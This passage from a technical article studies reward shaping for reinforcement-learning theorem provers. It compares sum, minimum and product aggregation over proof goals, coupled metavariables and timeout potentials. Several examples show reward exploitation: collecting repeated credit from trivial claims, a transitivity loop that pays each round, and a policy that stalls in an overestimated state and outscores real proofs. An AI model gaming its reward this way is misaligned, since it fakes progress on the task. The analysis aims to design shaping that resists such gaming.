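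A single estimate that is much too low does more damage. Suppose again that the split also produces goal D, and the network wrongly gives it p = 0.01. The potential falls from 0.4 to 0.01, so the split earns −0.39. Closing A, B and C then earns nothing while D is open. The product is hardly better, since closing all three raises it by less than 0.01. With the potential −Σ(1 − p), the split also gets a large penalty, but each closure still earns its full reward.

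Small random errors also lower the minimum, and more so when many goals are open. Suppose that every goal has a true chance of 0.8, and that each estimate is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. Each estimate is then correct on average, but the minimum of three averages 0.75 and the minimum of nine averages 0.72, because the rule always takes the lowest estimate. In a sum, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

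Overestimating a goal often has no effect. If the network estimates A at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the potential stays the same. An overestimate matters when the goal should have been the minimum. If A is false but estimated at 0.9, the potential after the split is still 0.5, although the true chance of success is 0. The prover can then close B and earn nothing, close C and earn 0.4, and still be unable to finish the proof.

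## Shaping each branch of the proof separately

The shaping theorem covers a prover that is in one state at a time. AlphaProof and NanoProof instead enter every branch separately after a split and then combine the branches' returns. A designer can still use potentials through branch-wise shaping, which gives each goal g its own potential Φ(g) and adds shaping rewards along the branches. The correct shaping term depends on how the prover combines the returns.

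Suppose a tactic with reward r replaces the goal g with the goals g_1, …, g_k. The value of g is then

V(g) = max over tactics of [ r + γ · (combined value of g_1, …, g_k) ]

where the combined value is the sum, the minimum or the product of V(g_1), …, V(g_k). The discount now depends on a goal's depth in the proof tree and not on the time at which the prover reaches it.

There seems to be no published shaping theorem for this equation. The three derivations below are new, but they only adapt the algebra of the 1999 proof, and each resembles a published result in another field.

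### Sums

If the returns add up, the shaping reward for a tactic is

F = γ Σ Φ(g_i) − Φ(g)

To check this, start from V(g) = max [ r + γ Σ V(g_i) ]. Subtract Φ(g) from both sides, then add and subtract γ Σ Φ(g_i) on the right:

V(g) − Φ(g) = max [ r + F + γ Σ (V(g_i) − Φ(g_i)) ]

This is the value equation with shaping, and V − Φ solves it. As in the ordinary case, shaping does not change which tactic is best. In a finished proof with γ = 1, the potential of every goal except the theorem is added once, when a tactic creates the goal, and subtracted once, when a tactic is applied to it. These terms cancel, so the shaping rewards of every finished proof add up to −Φ(theorem).

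With γ = 1, this gives the same reward as ordinary shaping with the potential Σ Φ(g) for the whole state, because the terms for goals the tactic doesn't change cancel. With γ below 1 and negative potentials, only the whole-state version gives the small idle reward for those unchanged goals.

An easy mistake is to treat each branch as an ordinary attempt and give it the reward γΦ(g_i) − Φ(g). A split into three goals then subtracts Φ(g) three times instead of once. In the running example, with minus the remaining steps as the potential, the split would earn 10 + 9 + 4 = 23 instead of 1. Stating the trivial claim 1 + 1 = 2 while a goal with potential −11 is open would earn 10 instead of −1. A prover could collect this reward repeatedly, as it can with closure credit.

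### Branching decision processes

In a branching Markov decision process, a controller chooses an action for each member of a population whose members can multiply or disappear, as bacteria do. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) defines the state as a list of entities. The controller picks one entity and an action, incurs a cost, and replaces the entity with a possibly empty list of new ones. If we read "goal" for "entity" and "tactic" for "action", this describes a prover whose goals do not affect each other.

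Hahn and colleagues prove that the lowest expected total cost of a list is the sum of the lowest expected total costs of its members. They also prove that the controller can always use the same action for entities of the same type without raising this cost. In one of their examples, a computing task takes 8 hours on a single server. Splitting it takes 1 hour and produces three tasks of 1.6 hours each, for a total of 5.8 hours.

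Splitting can also make the cost infinite. In a second example, a task takes 0.1 hours and creates two copies of itself with probability 0.3. Its expected total time x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.3 · 2x, so x is 0.25 hours. If the probability is 0.5 or more, the expected time is infinite. Discounting does not always prevent this in a proof tree. If the only available tactic replaces a goal with two copies of itself and γ = 0.99, each level of the tree adds 1.98 times as much discounted cost as the one above.

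The value equation can then have a meaningless solution. With a reward of −1 per tactic and γ = 1, the goal that always splits in two has the equation V = −1 + 2V. V = 1 solves this equation, but negative rewards cannot add up to 1. Hahn and colleagues exclude such solutions by requiring positive costs and considering only nonnegative totals. The equation then has at most one finite solution for each type of entity.

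Their main result concerns Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Their version adds up the estimates for all the offspring. They prove that it converges to the correct values if all rewards are negative and the learner independently picks a random value to update at each step. Shaping can make a reward positive, so the theorem does not directly cover shaped rewards. But a shaped learner that starts with all values at 0 makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the value Φ(g) for every tactic in g. Wiewiora proved this for ordinary decision processes in 2003, and the same algebra works for sums over branches. The convergence result should therefore carry over if Φ is never positive.

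### Does credit by branch help in practice?

The best evidence comes from branch and bound, a method for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver first ignores this requirement. If one of these variables comes out as 2.6, the solver splits the problem into one case where it is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. The solver must deal with both cases, just as a prover must prove both goals. Which variable it splits on strongly affects the size of the resulting tree.

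Scavuzzo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Branch with Tree MDPs*, model this as a tree Markov decision process, in which every action produces two next states. The value of a state is its reward plus the values of both children, so with a reward of −1 per node, the value is minus the number of nodes in the subtree. They prove that training can credit each decision with only the rewards below it in the tree and ignore all other later rewards. In a prover, a tactic used on goal A would then receive no credit or blame for what happens in B and C. Ordinary training also counts the rewards from B and C, which adds noise.

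This requires the two cases to be independent, and in branch and bound they are not quite independent, because a good solution found in one case lets the solver skip parts of the other. Scavuzzo and colleagues removed this link during training in two ways. One variant explored the tree depth-first, and the other told the solver the optimal value in advance. The table shows the average size of the final tree on test problems, where smaller is better:

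| Problem | Ordinary credit | Credit by branch, depth-first | Credit by branch, optimum known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auctions | 86.7 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| Set covering | 196.3 | 190.8 | 193.5 |
| Maximum independent set | 91.8 | 89.8 | 85.4 |
| Facility location | 393.2 | 360.4 | 325.4 |
| Multiple knapsack | 143.4 | 135.8 | 142.4 |

Only the gain in facility location is large, at 17% when the optimum is known. Learning was also faster on the three problems for which the main paper shows training curves. However, the variants differ both in how they assign credit and in how the solver ran during training, so the gain may not come from the credit alone. The solver's hand-made rule beat all three learned rules on every problem except multiple knapsack.

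Adding up the children's values is only one way to define the return in a tree. *SORREL* (2024), which also learns to branch, notes that there is "no definite way to define the future return" in a tree, and defines it by a random walk from the root downwards. A random walk visits one state at a time, so the 1999 theorem applies directly, and the shaping reward uses the average potential of the children. But an average is a poor measure for a prover. If a split produces nine trivial goals and one false one, a random walk that picks each goal with equal probability succeeds 90% of the time, even though the proof always fails.

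### Minimums

AlphaProof's return is that of the worst branch, so the value equation is

V(g) = max [ r + γ min V(g_i) ]

Here each branch needs its own shaping reward, F_i = γΦ(g_i) − Φ(g), and the prover has to add it before taking the minimum:

V'(g) = max [ r + min ( F_i + γV'(g_i) ) ]

To check that V' = V − Φ solves this, insert it into the inner bracket:

γΦ(g_i) − Φ(g) + γ(V(g_i) − Φ(g_i)) = γV(g_i) − Φ(g)

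The term Φ(g) is the same in every branch, so it can move outside the minimum. This leaves max [ r + γ min V(g_i) ] − Φ(g), which equals V(g) − Φ(g). Applying the full shaping reward in each branch gives splits too much reward when returns are summed across branches, but it is correct here because the minimum counts only one branch.

A single shaping reward per tactic, γ min Φ(g_i) − Φ(g), is safe for a prover that works through one sequence of states and adds up its rewards, but not when the return itself is a minimum. Suppose γ = 1 and two tactics have the same unshaped reward. One splits the goal into two, and the other replaces it with a single new goal. None of the new goals splits again, so ordinary shaping applies below them and their shaped values are V − Φ. The table leaves out the tactic's unshaped reward and Φ(g), which are the same for both tactics.

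| | Split into two goals | One new goal |
|---|---|---|
| True values V | −5 and −5 | −7 |
| Potentials Φ | −5 and −1 | −7 |
| Shaped values V − Φ | 0 and −4 | 0 |
| Score with a single shaping reward | −5 + (−4) = −9 | −7 + 0 = −7 |
| Score with one shaping reward per branch | min(−5 + 0, −1 − 4) = −5 | −7 + 0 = −7 |

The split has a true value of −5, which is better than the alternative's −7, but a single shaping reward values the split at −9, so the alternative wins. The calculation combines the lowest potential, which comes from the first goal, with the lowest shaped value, which comes from the second, so the result doesn't correspond to any real branch. The sum of two separate minimums is never more than the minimum of the sums, so this method can undervalue a split but never overvalue it. It undervalues a split by at most γ times the difference between the potential's largest and smallest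 errors among the new goals. Here the errors are 0 and 4, and the split is undervalued by 4. If the network overestimates every new goal by the same amount, the single shaping reward does no harm.

A search that looks for the hardest goal has to add each goal's Φ back to its shaped value before it compares goals. In the table, the shaped values 0 and −4 make the second goal look harder, although both need five more tactics.

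Closure credit is harmless with a minimum return and γ = 1. Every path from the theorem to the end of a branch contains exactly one closure, so the credit raises the return of every path by c. It equals the shaping reward for the potential Φ(g) = −c on each open goal g, which gives each branch of a split −c + c = 0 and gives a closure c. Ten trivial claims add ten branches, but the minimum return still includes the credit for only one closure. If returns are summed over branches instead, the same potential also penalizes splits, and closure credit omits that penalty.

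The closest published result concerns games, which are relevant because we can think of the minimum as the choice of an opponent who sends the prover into the branch that is worst for it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of such games, which are the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. As in the ordinary theorem, each player's value falls by that player's potential.

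The game also explains the failure in the table. After the split, but before the opponent chooses a goal, the game is in an intermediate state, which can have any potential, including min Φ(g_i) = −5. When the opponent chooses the second goal, the potential rises from −5 to −1, so the prover should receive a second shaping reward of +4. The single shaping reward leaves this out, and adding it changes the score from −9 to the correct −5.

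### Products

In QEDCartographer's equation, the value of a tactic is γ Π V(g_i). Additive shaping does not work here. For a split into two goals with γ = 1, the bonus that would turn V into V − Φ is

V(g_1)Φ(g_2) + V(g_2)Φ(g_1) − Φ(g_1)Φ(g_2) − Φ(g)

This contains the unknown values V, so the designer cannot calculate it from the potential. The obvious substitute, Φ(g_1)Φ(g_2) − Φ(g), can reverse the order of two tactics. Suppose one tactic produces two goals that each have a 0.9 chance of success and a potential of 0.5, and another produces one goal whose chance and potential are both 0.6. The first tactic is better, with a 0.81 chance of success against 0.6 for the second. But with the substitute, again leaving out Φ(g), the first scores 0.25 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.41 and the second scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6.

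Multiplication works instead. If all potentials are positive, the designer can multiply the value of each tactic by

Π Φ(g_i) / Φ(g)

The shaped value is then V' = V/Φ, since the potentials of the new goals cancel:

γ · [ Π Φ(g_i) / Φ(g) ] · Π [ V(g_i) / Φ(g_i) ] = γ Π V(g_i) / Φ(g)

Shaping divides the value of every tactic for g by the same positive number, so the order of the tactics stays the same. In the running example, with the provability estimates as potentials, the factor is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 for the split and 1.11, 1.25 and 2 for closing A, B and C. The four factors multiply to 2.5, which is 1/0.4, and every finished proof of the same goal has this product. As with the potential Σ log p, the credit for closing a goal does not depend on what else is open.

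These factors scale the return instead of adding to it, so they are not rewards in the usual sense. A search that already multiplies values can include them easily, but standard reinforcement learning software is built for rewards that are added together.

This result has a close published counterpart in the theory of weighted tree automata, which assign a weight to a tree by multiplying the weights of the rules used at its nodes. Hanneforth, Maletti and Quernheim (2017), in *Pushing for weighted tree automata*, move weight between neighbouring rules. They multiply each rule by a factor for its parent node and divide it by the factors for its children, and prove that the total weight of every tree stays the same. With 1/Φ as the factor, the change to each rule is exactly Π Φ(g_i) / Φ(g). (In shaping, the factor 1/Φ(theorem) remains at the root, but it is the same for every proof.)

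Taking logarithms turns their result into the rule for sums with γ = 1. Their result does not cover minimums, because the method has to undo the operation that combines the children. Division undoes multiplication, but the minimum of 5 and 7 is 5, and the 7 can't be recovered from that.

### Logarithms and random outcomes

If every tactic has a fixed outcome, a designer can avoid multiplicative factors by learning L = log V. The equation becomes

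L(g) = max [ log γ + Σ L(g_i) ]

This is a sum with a reward of log γ per tactic, and the shaping reward is Σ log Φ(g_i) − log Φ(g).

This equivalence fails when outcomes are random. Tactics in Lean are deterministic, but an action can also be a request to a language model, such as "find a useful lemma", which may return something different each time. Suppose one action always leads to a goal with a 0.5 chance of success, while a second leads half the time to a goal with a 0.9 chance and half the time to one with a 0.2 chance. The second action is better because its average chance is 0.55. But its average logarithm is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the first, so a prover that maximizes the expected logarithm picks the wrong action. If one possible outcome is a goal with no chance of success, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the prover would reject the action however good the other outcomes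 are.

The multiplicative factor does not have this problem if the designer applies it to each outcome before averaging. Φ(g) does not depend on the outcome, so dividing by it does not change the ranking of the averages. The shaping rewards for sums and minimums also work with random outcomes for this reason. Σ log p is still a safe potential for a whole proof state, because there it is added to the return rather than replacing it.

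### Equations with more than one solution

Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2012), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, study how a controller can maximize the probability that a population dies out. For a prover, the population is the set of open goals, and extinction means that none are left. The best extinction probability for each type satisfies an equation that multiplies the extinction probabilities of the offspring and averages the product over the possible outcomes. As with sums, an optimal controller can always use the same action for members of the same type.

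The equation can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest that is not negative. Suppose the only action available for a goal closes it with probability 0.4 and replaces it with two copies of itself with probability 0.6. Its chance of success x satisfies

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

Both x = 1 and x = 2/3 solve this, and the true chance is 2/3. The product is also harder to compute than the sum. Etessami and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that approximates the probabilities to any precision, but the exact values can be irrational. When rewards are positive and add up, the equations are linear apart from the maximum, and linear programming solves them exactly.

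Shaping does not change which solution is correct, because dividing all solutions by the same positive potentials keeps the smallest one smallest. But it doesn't help a network find that solution. The simplest problem is a tactic that leads back to the same goal. With γ = 1 its equation is x = x, so a network could assign the goal any value from 0 to 1 and still satisfy it. A discount removes this particular problem, since x = 0.99x has only the solution 0. Kripner and Straka remove it by discarding any tactic that produces a goal equivalent to one already on the path back to the theorem. In a representative run of NanoProof, this eliminated 18% of the tactics that Lean would otherwise have accepted.

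## Goals that are not independent

The product is exact only if success on one goal does not change the chance of success on another. The sum of remaining steps requires that a tactic used on one goal leaves the others unchanged. Both conditions can fail when two goals contain the same undetermined term or when the same obstacle blocks both.

### Metavariables

A metavariable is a term that the prover has not chosen yet. Lean marks it with a question mark. Take the false theorem that some natural number n satisfies n < 2 and n > 5. The tactic `apply Exists.intro` postpones the choice of n, and `constructor` then splits the "and" into two goals:

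- `?n < 2`
- `?n > 5`

Suppose the open goals are `?n < 2` and `?n > 5`. Each is provable on its own, the first with n = 0 and the second with n = 6, but `?n` stands for the same number in both, so they can't be proved together. A network that evaluates each goal separately should give each p = 1. The product and the minimum are then both 1, while the true probability of proving both goals is 0. The separate estimates fit a weaker theorem, that some number is below 2 and some number, possibly a different one, is above 5.

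*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the goals share a number `?x` that must be both odd and perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. Each condition is easy to meet alone, since 1 is odd and 6 is perfect, but whether an odd perfect number exists is one of the oldest unsolved problems in mathematics.

Coupling also causes trouble when the theorem is true. *Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023), a paper on a proof search tactic for Lean, discusses the rule that x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z. Applying this rule to the goal `x ≤ z` leaves two goals, `x ≤ ?y` and `?y ≤ z`. Reflexivity (every number is at most itself) closes the first by setting `?y` to x. The second then becomes `x ≤ z`, the original goal.

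Suppose `x ≤ z` needs 11 tactics. Each of the two new goals appears to need only one, so the potential −Σ d(g) rises from −11 to −2 and then falls back to −11. The shaping rewards of +9 and −9 cancel. Closure credit, by contrast, gives the prover a reward of c in every round of this loop.

Rocq has the same feature, called existential variables. *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (2024) explains that a goal in Rocq can refer to earlier goals in the list.

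### How often goals are coupled

There seems to be no published percentage of how often goals are coupled. Aniva (2024) writes in *Search and Metavariable Coupling* that coupling "does not appear often", which is why some papers could leave it out. Kripner and Straka note that the nodes of their proof trees "occasionally" contain more than one goal. These nodes could be counted in their current LeanTree dataset, which lists the goals at every node of 92,927 proof trees.

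Such a count might be too low for a prover mid-search, because the dataset comes from finished human proofs, and people often fill in undetermined terms before they publish. Aniva and colleagues give the example of a proof about limits, which usually begins by stating a value for δ that its author worked out last.

How often goals are coupled also depends on the available tactics. Nazrin, a small prover for Lean, uses a fixed set of simple tactics, none of which takes an arbitrary number or expression as an argument, so it often has to build a term step by step while other goals already refer to that term. To measure the effect, Aniva and colleagues define the cross-section of a goal as the number of goals coupled to it and its ancestors. Two unrelated goals have a cross-section of 1, while `?x : ℕ` and `?x - 2 = 0` have a cross-section of 2. They tried to convert 170,180 library theorems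 into proofs with these tactics and succeeded for about 58%. The converted proofs generally had low cross-sections, but some had high ones.

### Estimating coupled goals together

The usual remedy is to estimate coupled goals as one unit. Limperg and From define the units precisely. They link two goals if both depend on the same metavariable, and put all goals that are connected through a chain of links into one group. Suppose four goals contain these metavariables:

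| Goal | Metavariables |
|---|---|
| G₁ | `?x` |
| G₂ | `?x`, `?y` |
| G₃ | `?y` |
| G₄ | `?z` |

G₁, G₂ and G₃ form one group, although G₁ and G₃ have no metavariable in common. G₄ is a group of its own.

HyperTree Proof Search, LeanTree and NanoProof all split a proof state only between groups of interdependent goals, never within one. Lample and colleagues contrast this with an earlier prover by Polu and Sutskever, which gave the network the entire proof state. Keeping the state whole also handles dependencies between goals correctly, but it prevents the search from working on independent goals in parallel and from reusing a goal that it reaches by two routes.

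The sum, product and minimum can then be taken over groups instead of goals. In the false theorem above, `?n < 2` and `?n > 5` form a single group, and a network that takes both as input can give the pair an estimate of 0.

A group breaks up once the prover chooses the shared term. Kripner and colleagues use the goal `2 ≤ 5` as an example. Transitivity leaves `2 ≤ ?m`, `?m ≤ 5` and, for technical reasons, a third goal that asks for the number `?m` itself. The table compares a potential that counts goals with one that counts groups, for c = 1 and γ = 1:

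| Tactic | Goals afterwards | Groups afterwards | Reward, counting goals | Reward, counting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply transitivity | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Choose `?m` = 3 | 2 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Close `2 ≤ 3` | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Close `3 ≤ 5` | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Both totals are +1, but counting groups moves the penalty to the step where the prover chooses `?m`. Neither count differs between a good choice and a bad one, but a good provability estimate does, because `?m` = 3 leaves two true goals and `?m` = 7 leaves the false goal `7 ≤ 5`.

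If coupling is rare, the training data contains few groups with several goals, and the network's estimates for them may be poor. Grouping prevents a mistake in the formula, but the network still has to learn which combinations are possible.

Aesop handles coupling by copying goals. When a tactic closes `?n < 2` by setting `?n` to 0, Aesop adds the goal `0 > 5` below that tactic. If the search begins with the other goal and sets `?n` to 6, it adds `6 < 2`. A proof of either original goal now includes a proof of the other, so Aesop counts the group as proved when one of its goals is proved, and the group's value is the maximum of its goals' values. Here both are 0, which is correct. Copying lets a search consider several values of `?n` side by side, but it repeats work because each copy starts without the progress already made on the original. *Pantograph* (2024), a tool that connects provers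 to Lean, reports which goals are coupled and lets the user choose how to handle them.

The order in which a prover attempts the goals also matters. Nazrin starts with the goals that mention an undetermined term and leaves the term itself until later. With the goals `?x : ℕ` and `?x ≥ 2`, reflexivity proves the second and sets `?x` to 2. A prover that starts with the easiest-looking goal would choose `?x : ℕ`, which any number closes, and might pick 0, making the second goal false.

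### Dependence without a shared term

Goals can also succeed or fail together when they share no metavariable. Three goals may all need a lemma that the library lacks. Or the prover may have discarded a hypothesis just before a split, making several of the new goals false.

Suppose a network gives each of three goals an estimate of 0.8. The chance of proving all three depends on how the failures overlap:

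- If the goals are independent, the chance is 0.8³ = 0.512.
- If all three need the same lemma and nothing else is difficult, the prover proves either all of them or none. The chance is 0.8.
- Suppose the original statement has a 60% chance of being false, with exactly one counterexample, and the three goals come from a case split. If the counterexample is equally likely to fall into each case, every case has a 0.8 chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is only 0.4.

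The last two values are the extremes. For k goals with the estimates p,

max(0, Σp − (k − 1)) ≤ chance of proving all k goals ≤ min p

The upper bound holds because a prover that proves every goal also proves the least likely one. As before, the lower bound is 1 plus the potential −Σ(1 − p), or 0 if that is negative. These bounds are called the Fréchet inequalities.

| Goals | Lower bound | Product | Minimum |
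|---|---|---|---|
| Three with p = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.8 |
| A, B and C from the running example | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Ten with p = 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Six with p = 0.5 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.5 |

The minimum is the highest value that the estimates allow, and the product always lies between the lower and upper bounds. When there are six doubtful goals and the prover closes one with p = 0.5, the lower bound stays at 0, but the potential −Σ(1 − p) rises by 0.5.

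In the case with a single counterexample, −Σ(1 − p) is the right potential. The original statement has p = 0.4, so its potential is −0.6. The potential is still −0.6 after the split, so the reward for the split is zero. This is correct because splitting into cases did not change the chance that the statement is true. With the product, the reward would be +0.112, and with the minimum it would be +0.4.

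Such errors come from the network's estimates, as the missing lemma shows. In any given state, the library either contains the lemma or lacks it. If the prover tries each goal separately, its true success rates are therefore either 1, 1 and 1 or 0, 0 and 0, and their product is exact in both cases. But a network that cannot tell the two cases apart gives the average, 0.8, for each goal. Multiplying these averages gives 0.512, although the average of the products is 0.8. A network that could tell whether the lemma was missing would remove the error without any change to the rule.

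Closing one goal can also reveal something about the others. Once the prover has closed the first of the three, the lemma must exist, and the chance of finishing jumps from 0.8 to 1. The product of fixed estimates instead rises from 0.512 to 0.64, then to 0.8 and then to 1, so it spreads the credit over all three closures. The text of the remaining goals does not change after the first closure, so an estimate that depends only on a goal's text cannot jump, but a potential that also depends on the history of the attempt can.

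Shared obstacles seem more common in proofs than counterexamples that fall into exactly one case. If so, the true chance of proving all the goals usually lies between the product of their individual chances and the smallest of those chances. Developers could check this in their logs by comparing how often the prover finishes all the goals of a split with the product of the estimates for each goal.

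The bounds don't help when goals share a metavariable. For `?n < 2` and `?n > 5`, both bounds are 1, although no value of `?n` satisfies both goals. The bounds assume that each p is the chance of proving a goal in the same attempt as the others, but the estimate for `?n > 5` treats `?n` as free, even though closing the first goal assigns it a value.

### Duplicated and shared goals

The same goal can appear twice in a proof state. Suppose a split produces two copies of goal C, which has p = 0.5 and needs seven tactics. A prover that stores its proofs can use one proof for both copies, so its chance of proving both is 0.5. The minimum also gives 0.5, but the product counts C twice and gives 0.25. The sum of remaining steps is 14, although the prover has to find only seven tactics.

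Removing duplicate goals before combining the estimates avoids counting the same goal more than once. NanoProof's cycle detection already compares goals while ignoring their names, order and spacing, and the same comparison would find duplicates.

It would not find a lemma that two different goals will need later. Suppose that goals P and Q each have a direct proof that costs 5. Each also has a proof that costs 1 once a lemma L is available, and L costs 6:

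| Plan | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Prove P and Q directly | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Prove L once and use it for both | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 |
| Prove P directly and Q from L | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 |

The recursion that Jain and colleagues use in LEVER counts L each time it is used. A proof through L then appears to total 7 for either goal, so the recursion selects the direct proof for both, and the overall total is 10. Counting L only once reveals the plan with the smallest total, but the best choice for P then depends on the choice for Q. Jain and colleagues note, citing a 1974 paper by Sahni, that finding the proof with the smallest total is then NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

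Their workaround counts each shared subgoal only toward its owner, the goal whose decomposition introduced it first, and adds nothing for other goals that use it. Ownership depends only on the order in which the search created the nodes, which keeps the values from oscillating. The drawback is that the total can omit a shared subgoal that the plan needs. Suppose P owns L. The direct proof of P counts as 5 and the proof through L counts as 7, so the method selects the direct one. L adds nothing for Q, so the method selects Q's proof through L, which counts as 1. The estimated total is 6, but this is the third plan in the table, whose true total is 12.

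### Tactics that act on several goals

Most Lean tactics act on one goal, but `all_goals simp` runs the simplifier on every open goal, and `t <;> simp` runs it on every goal that the tactic `t` produces. Suppose one such tactic closes both A and B in the running example. The product rises from 0.36 to 0.50, as it would if the prover closed them one after the other. The sum of remaining steps rises from −10 to −7, a gain of 3 from one step.

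With a perfect potential, no tactic could produce a net gain like this. The potential of −10 was too low, because the three goals need only eight steps when such a tactic is available. The additive heuristic in planning makes the same error when one action helps with several facts. `all_goals` could also apply each of the seven tactics for C to both copies at once, so the total should be 7, not 14.

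Kripner and colleagues note that these tactics do not fit into a proof tree, in which each tactic belongs to one node. A prover that enters each branch separately mostly avoids the problem, since `all_goals` then applies only to that branch's goals, but it has to run the simplifier again in every branch.

### Which shaping rewards remain safe

Coupling makes the estimates worse, but the shaping theorem still holds. It requires only that Φ is a function of the state, and the state includes the metavariables and any values they already have. The product is therefore a valid potential even when it assigns 1 to an impossible pair. Suppose γ = 1 and the false theorem about n starts with an estimate of 0.1. Splitting it into `?n < 2` and `?n > 5` gives a shaping reward of +0.9. Closing the first goal with n = 0 turns the second into `0 > 5`, whose estimate is 0, so this step gives −1. The total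 is −0.1, the same as for any other attempt at this theorem that ends with potential 0.

Branch-wise shaping loses its guarantee, because its value equation assumes that nothing outside a branch can change the goals in it. The loop with `x ≤ z` shows what can happen. The table again uses minus the number of remaining steps as the potential and leaves out the goal for `?y` itself:

| Tactic | Potential of the whole state | Branch-wise shaping |
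|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | +9 | +9 |
| Reflexivity on `x ≤ ?y` | −9 | +1 |
| Total for one round | 0 | +10 |

With branch-wise shaping, the reward for reflexivity covers only the goal it closes, whose potential rises from −1 to 0. The potential of the other goal also falls from −1 to −11, but no reward includes this drop. After a penalty of 1 for each of the two tactics, the prover gains 8 per round and returns to `x ≤ z`, where it can repeat the loop.

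Treating each group as one branch restores the guarantee, provided that every tactic acts within a single group. Both goals of the loop are then in the same branch. The first reward adds the potential that the network assigns to the pair and the second subtracts it, so the total reward for a round is again 0, whatever that potential is. Goals that depend on each other without sharing a term, for example through a missing lemma, do not need to be grouped. Their dependence makes the potentials less accurate, but the guarantee does not require accurate potentials.

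## Finished proofs, timeouts and estimates that change during training

A shaping reward of the correct form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) can still change which policy is best if an attempt ends in a state whose potential isn't 0, or if a state's potential changes between the prover entering and leaving it. Both happen in theorem proving because many attempts end with goals still open and the potential often comes from a network that is still being trained.

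### What is left at the end of an attempt

When the shaping rewards of an attempt telescope, a term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains that depends on where the attempt ends. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other with reward 100 and potential 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the end state with reward 0 when γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

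Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the last step to 0, but the 2017 paper explains that this fails because the leftover potential then comes from the state before the last one. Suppose a prover uses the product of provability estimates with γ = 1 and receives no shaping reward for the tactic that completes the proof. It keeps a potential of 0.5 if it closes C last and 0.9 if it closes A last, so closing A last earns it 0.4 more for the same proof. The prover must also receive the last shaping reward, computed with 0 as the potential of the end state.

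With γ = 1, any other constant also works, as long as all end states share it. With γ below 1, a shared positive constant favours short attempts, including short failures. For example, with γ = 0.99, a constant of 1 adds 0.90 to the return of a 10-tactic attempt but only 0.61 to that of a 50-tactic attempt.

### The value of an empty list

A sum over no goals is 0, so goal counts, sums of remaining steps and all the sums of provability estimates give a finished proof the right potential. A product over no goals is 1. The minimum of an empty list is undefined until the designer chooses a value, and Python's `min` function raises an error. The natural choice is 1 for provability estimates, because adding a goal with p = 1 never changes the minimum, and 0 for −max d, because adding a goal that needs no steps never changes the maximum.

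If a designer leaves the potential of a finished proof at 1, every finished proof earns an extra γ^T. When the only reward is 1 for success, this multiplies the reward for success by 1 + γ and does not change how approaches rank, provided that failed attempts end at potential 0. If there is any other reward, the ranking can change. Suppose each tactic carries a penalty of 0.02 and γ = 1. One approach uses 5 tactics and succeeds 60% of the time, and another uses 12 tactics and succeeds 70% of the time. Their returns are 0.50 and 0.46, so the shorter approach is better. With the extra 1 for success, the returns become 1.10 and 1.16, and the longer approach ranks higher.

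There are two ways to remove the 1. The designer can set the potential of end states to 0, or subtract 1 from the product everywhere, so that Φ = Π p − 1. In the running example, with γ = 1, they give these shaping rewards:

| Step | End value set to 0 | 1 subtracted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Split into A, B and C | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Close A | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Close B | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Close C | −0.50 | +0.50 |
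| Total | −0.40 | +0.60 |

Both methods are safe, since their totals differ by 1 for every attempt. Subtracting 1 helps by giving the finishing tactic a positive shaping reward. But failed attempts must also end at potential 0, which is now the highest possible value. An attempt that fails with A, B and C open therefore receives +0.64 at its last step, where the other method gives −0.36. A learner that has not yet found any proof may learn to fail quickly as a result.

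### Timeouts with open goals

Suppose a designer gives finished proofs potential 0 but lets an attempt that times out keep the potential of its last state. The theorem has potential Φ = 0.4, a finished proof gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 1. One policy always turns the theorem into a false statement to which the network wrongly assigns potential 0.9, then stalls until the timeout. Another policy finishes the proof in 60% of attempts and otherwise times out in a state with potential 0.1.

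| Policy | True return | Shaped return, timeout keeps its potential | Shaped return, timeout has potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls at 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Finishes 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · (−0.3) = 0.24 | 0.2 |

The stalling policy scores higher, although it never proves anything. If the potential at the timeout is set to 0, the stalling policy loses 0.9 at its last step, and the difference between the policies returns to 0.6, its value without shaping.

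The damage depends on the aggregation rule. The table shows the leftover Φ(s_T) for attempts that time out in four different states, again with γ = 1. Each trivial claim in the last column has p = 1 and needs one tactic.

| Potential | Original goal | C alone | A, B and C | C and ten trivial claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(number of goals) | −1 | −1 | −3 | −11 |
| −Σ d | −11 | −7 | −10 | −17 |
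| −max d | −8 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Σ p | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| −Σ (1 − p) | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Σ log p | −0.92 | −0.69 | −1.02 | −0.69 |
| Π p | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| min p | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

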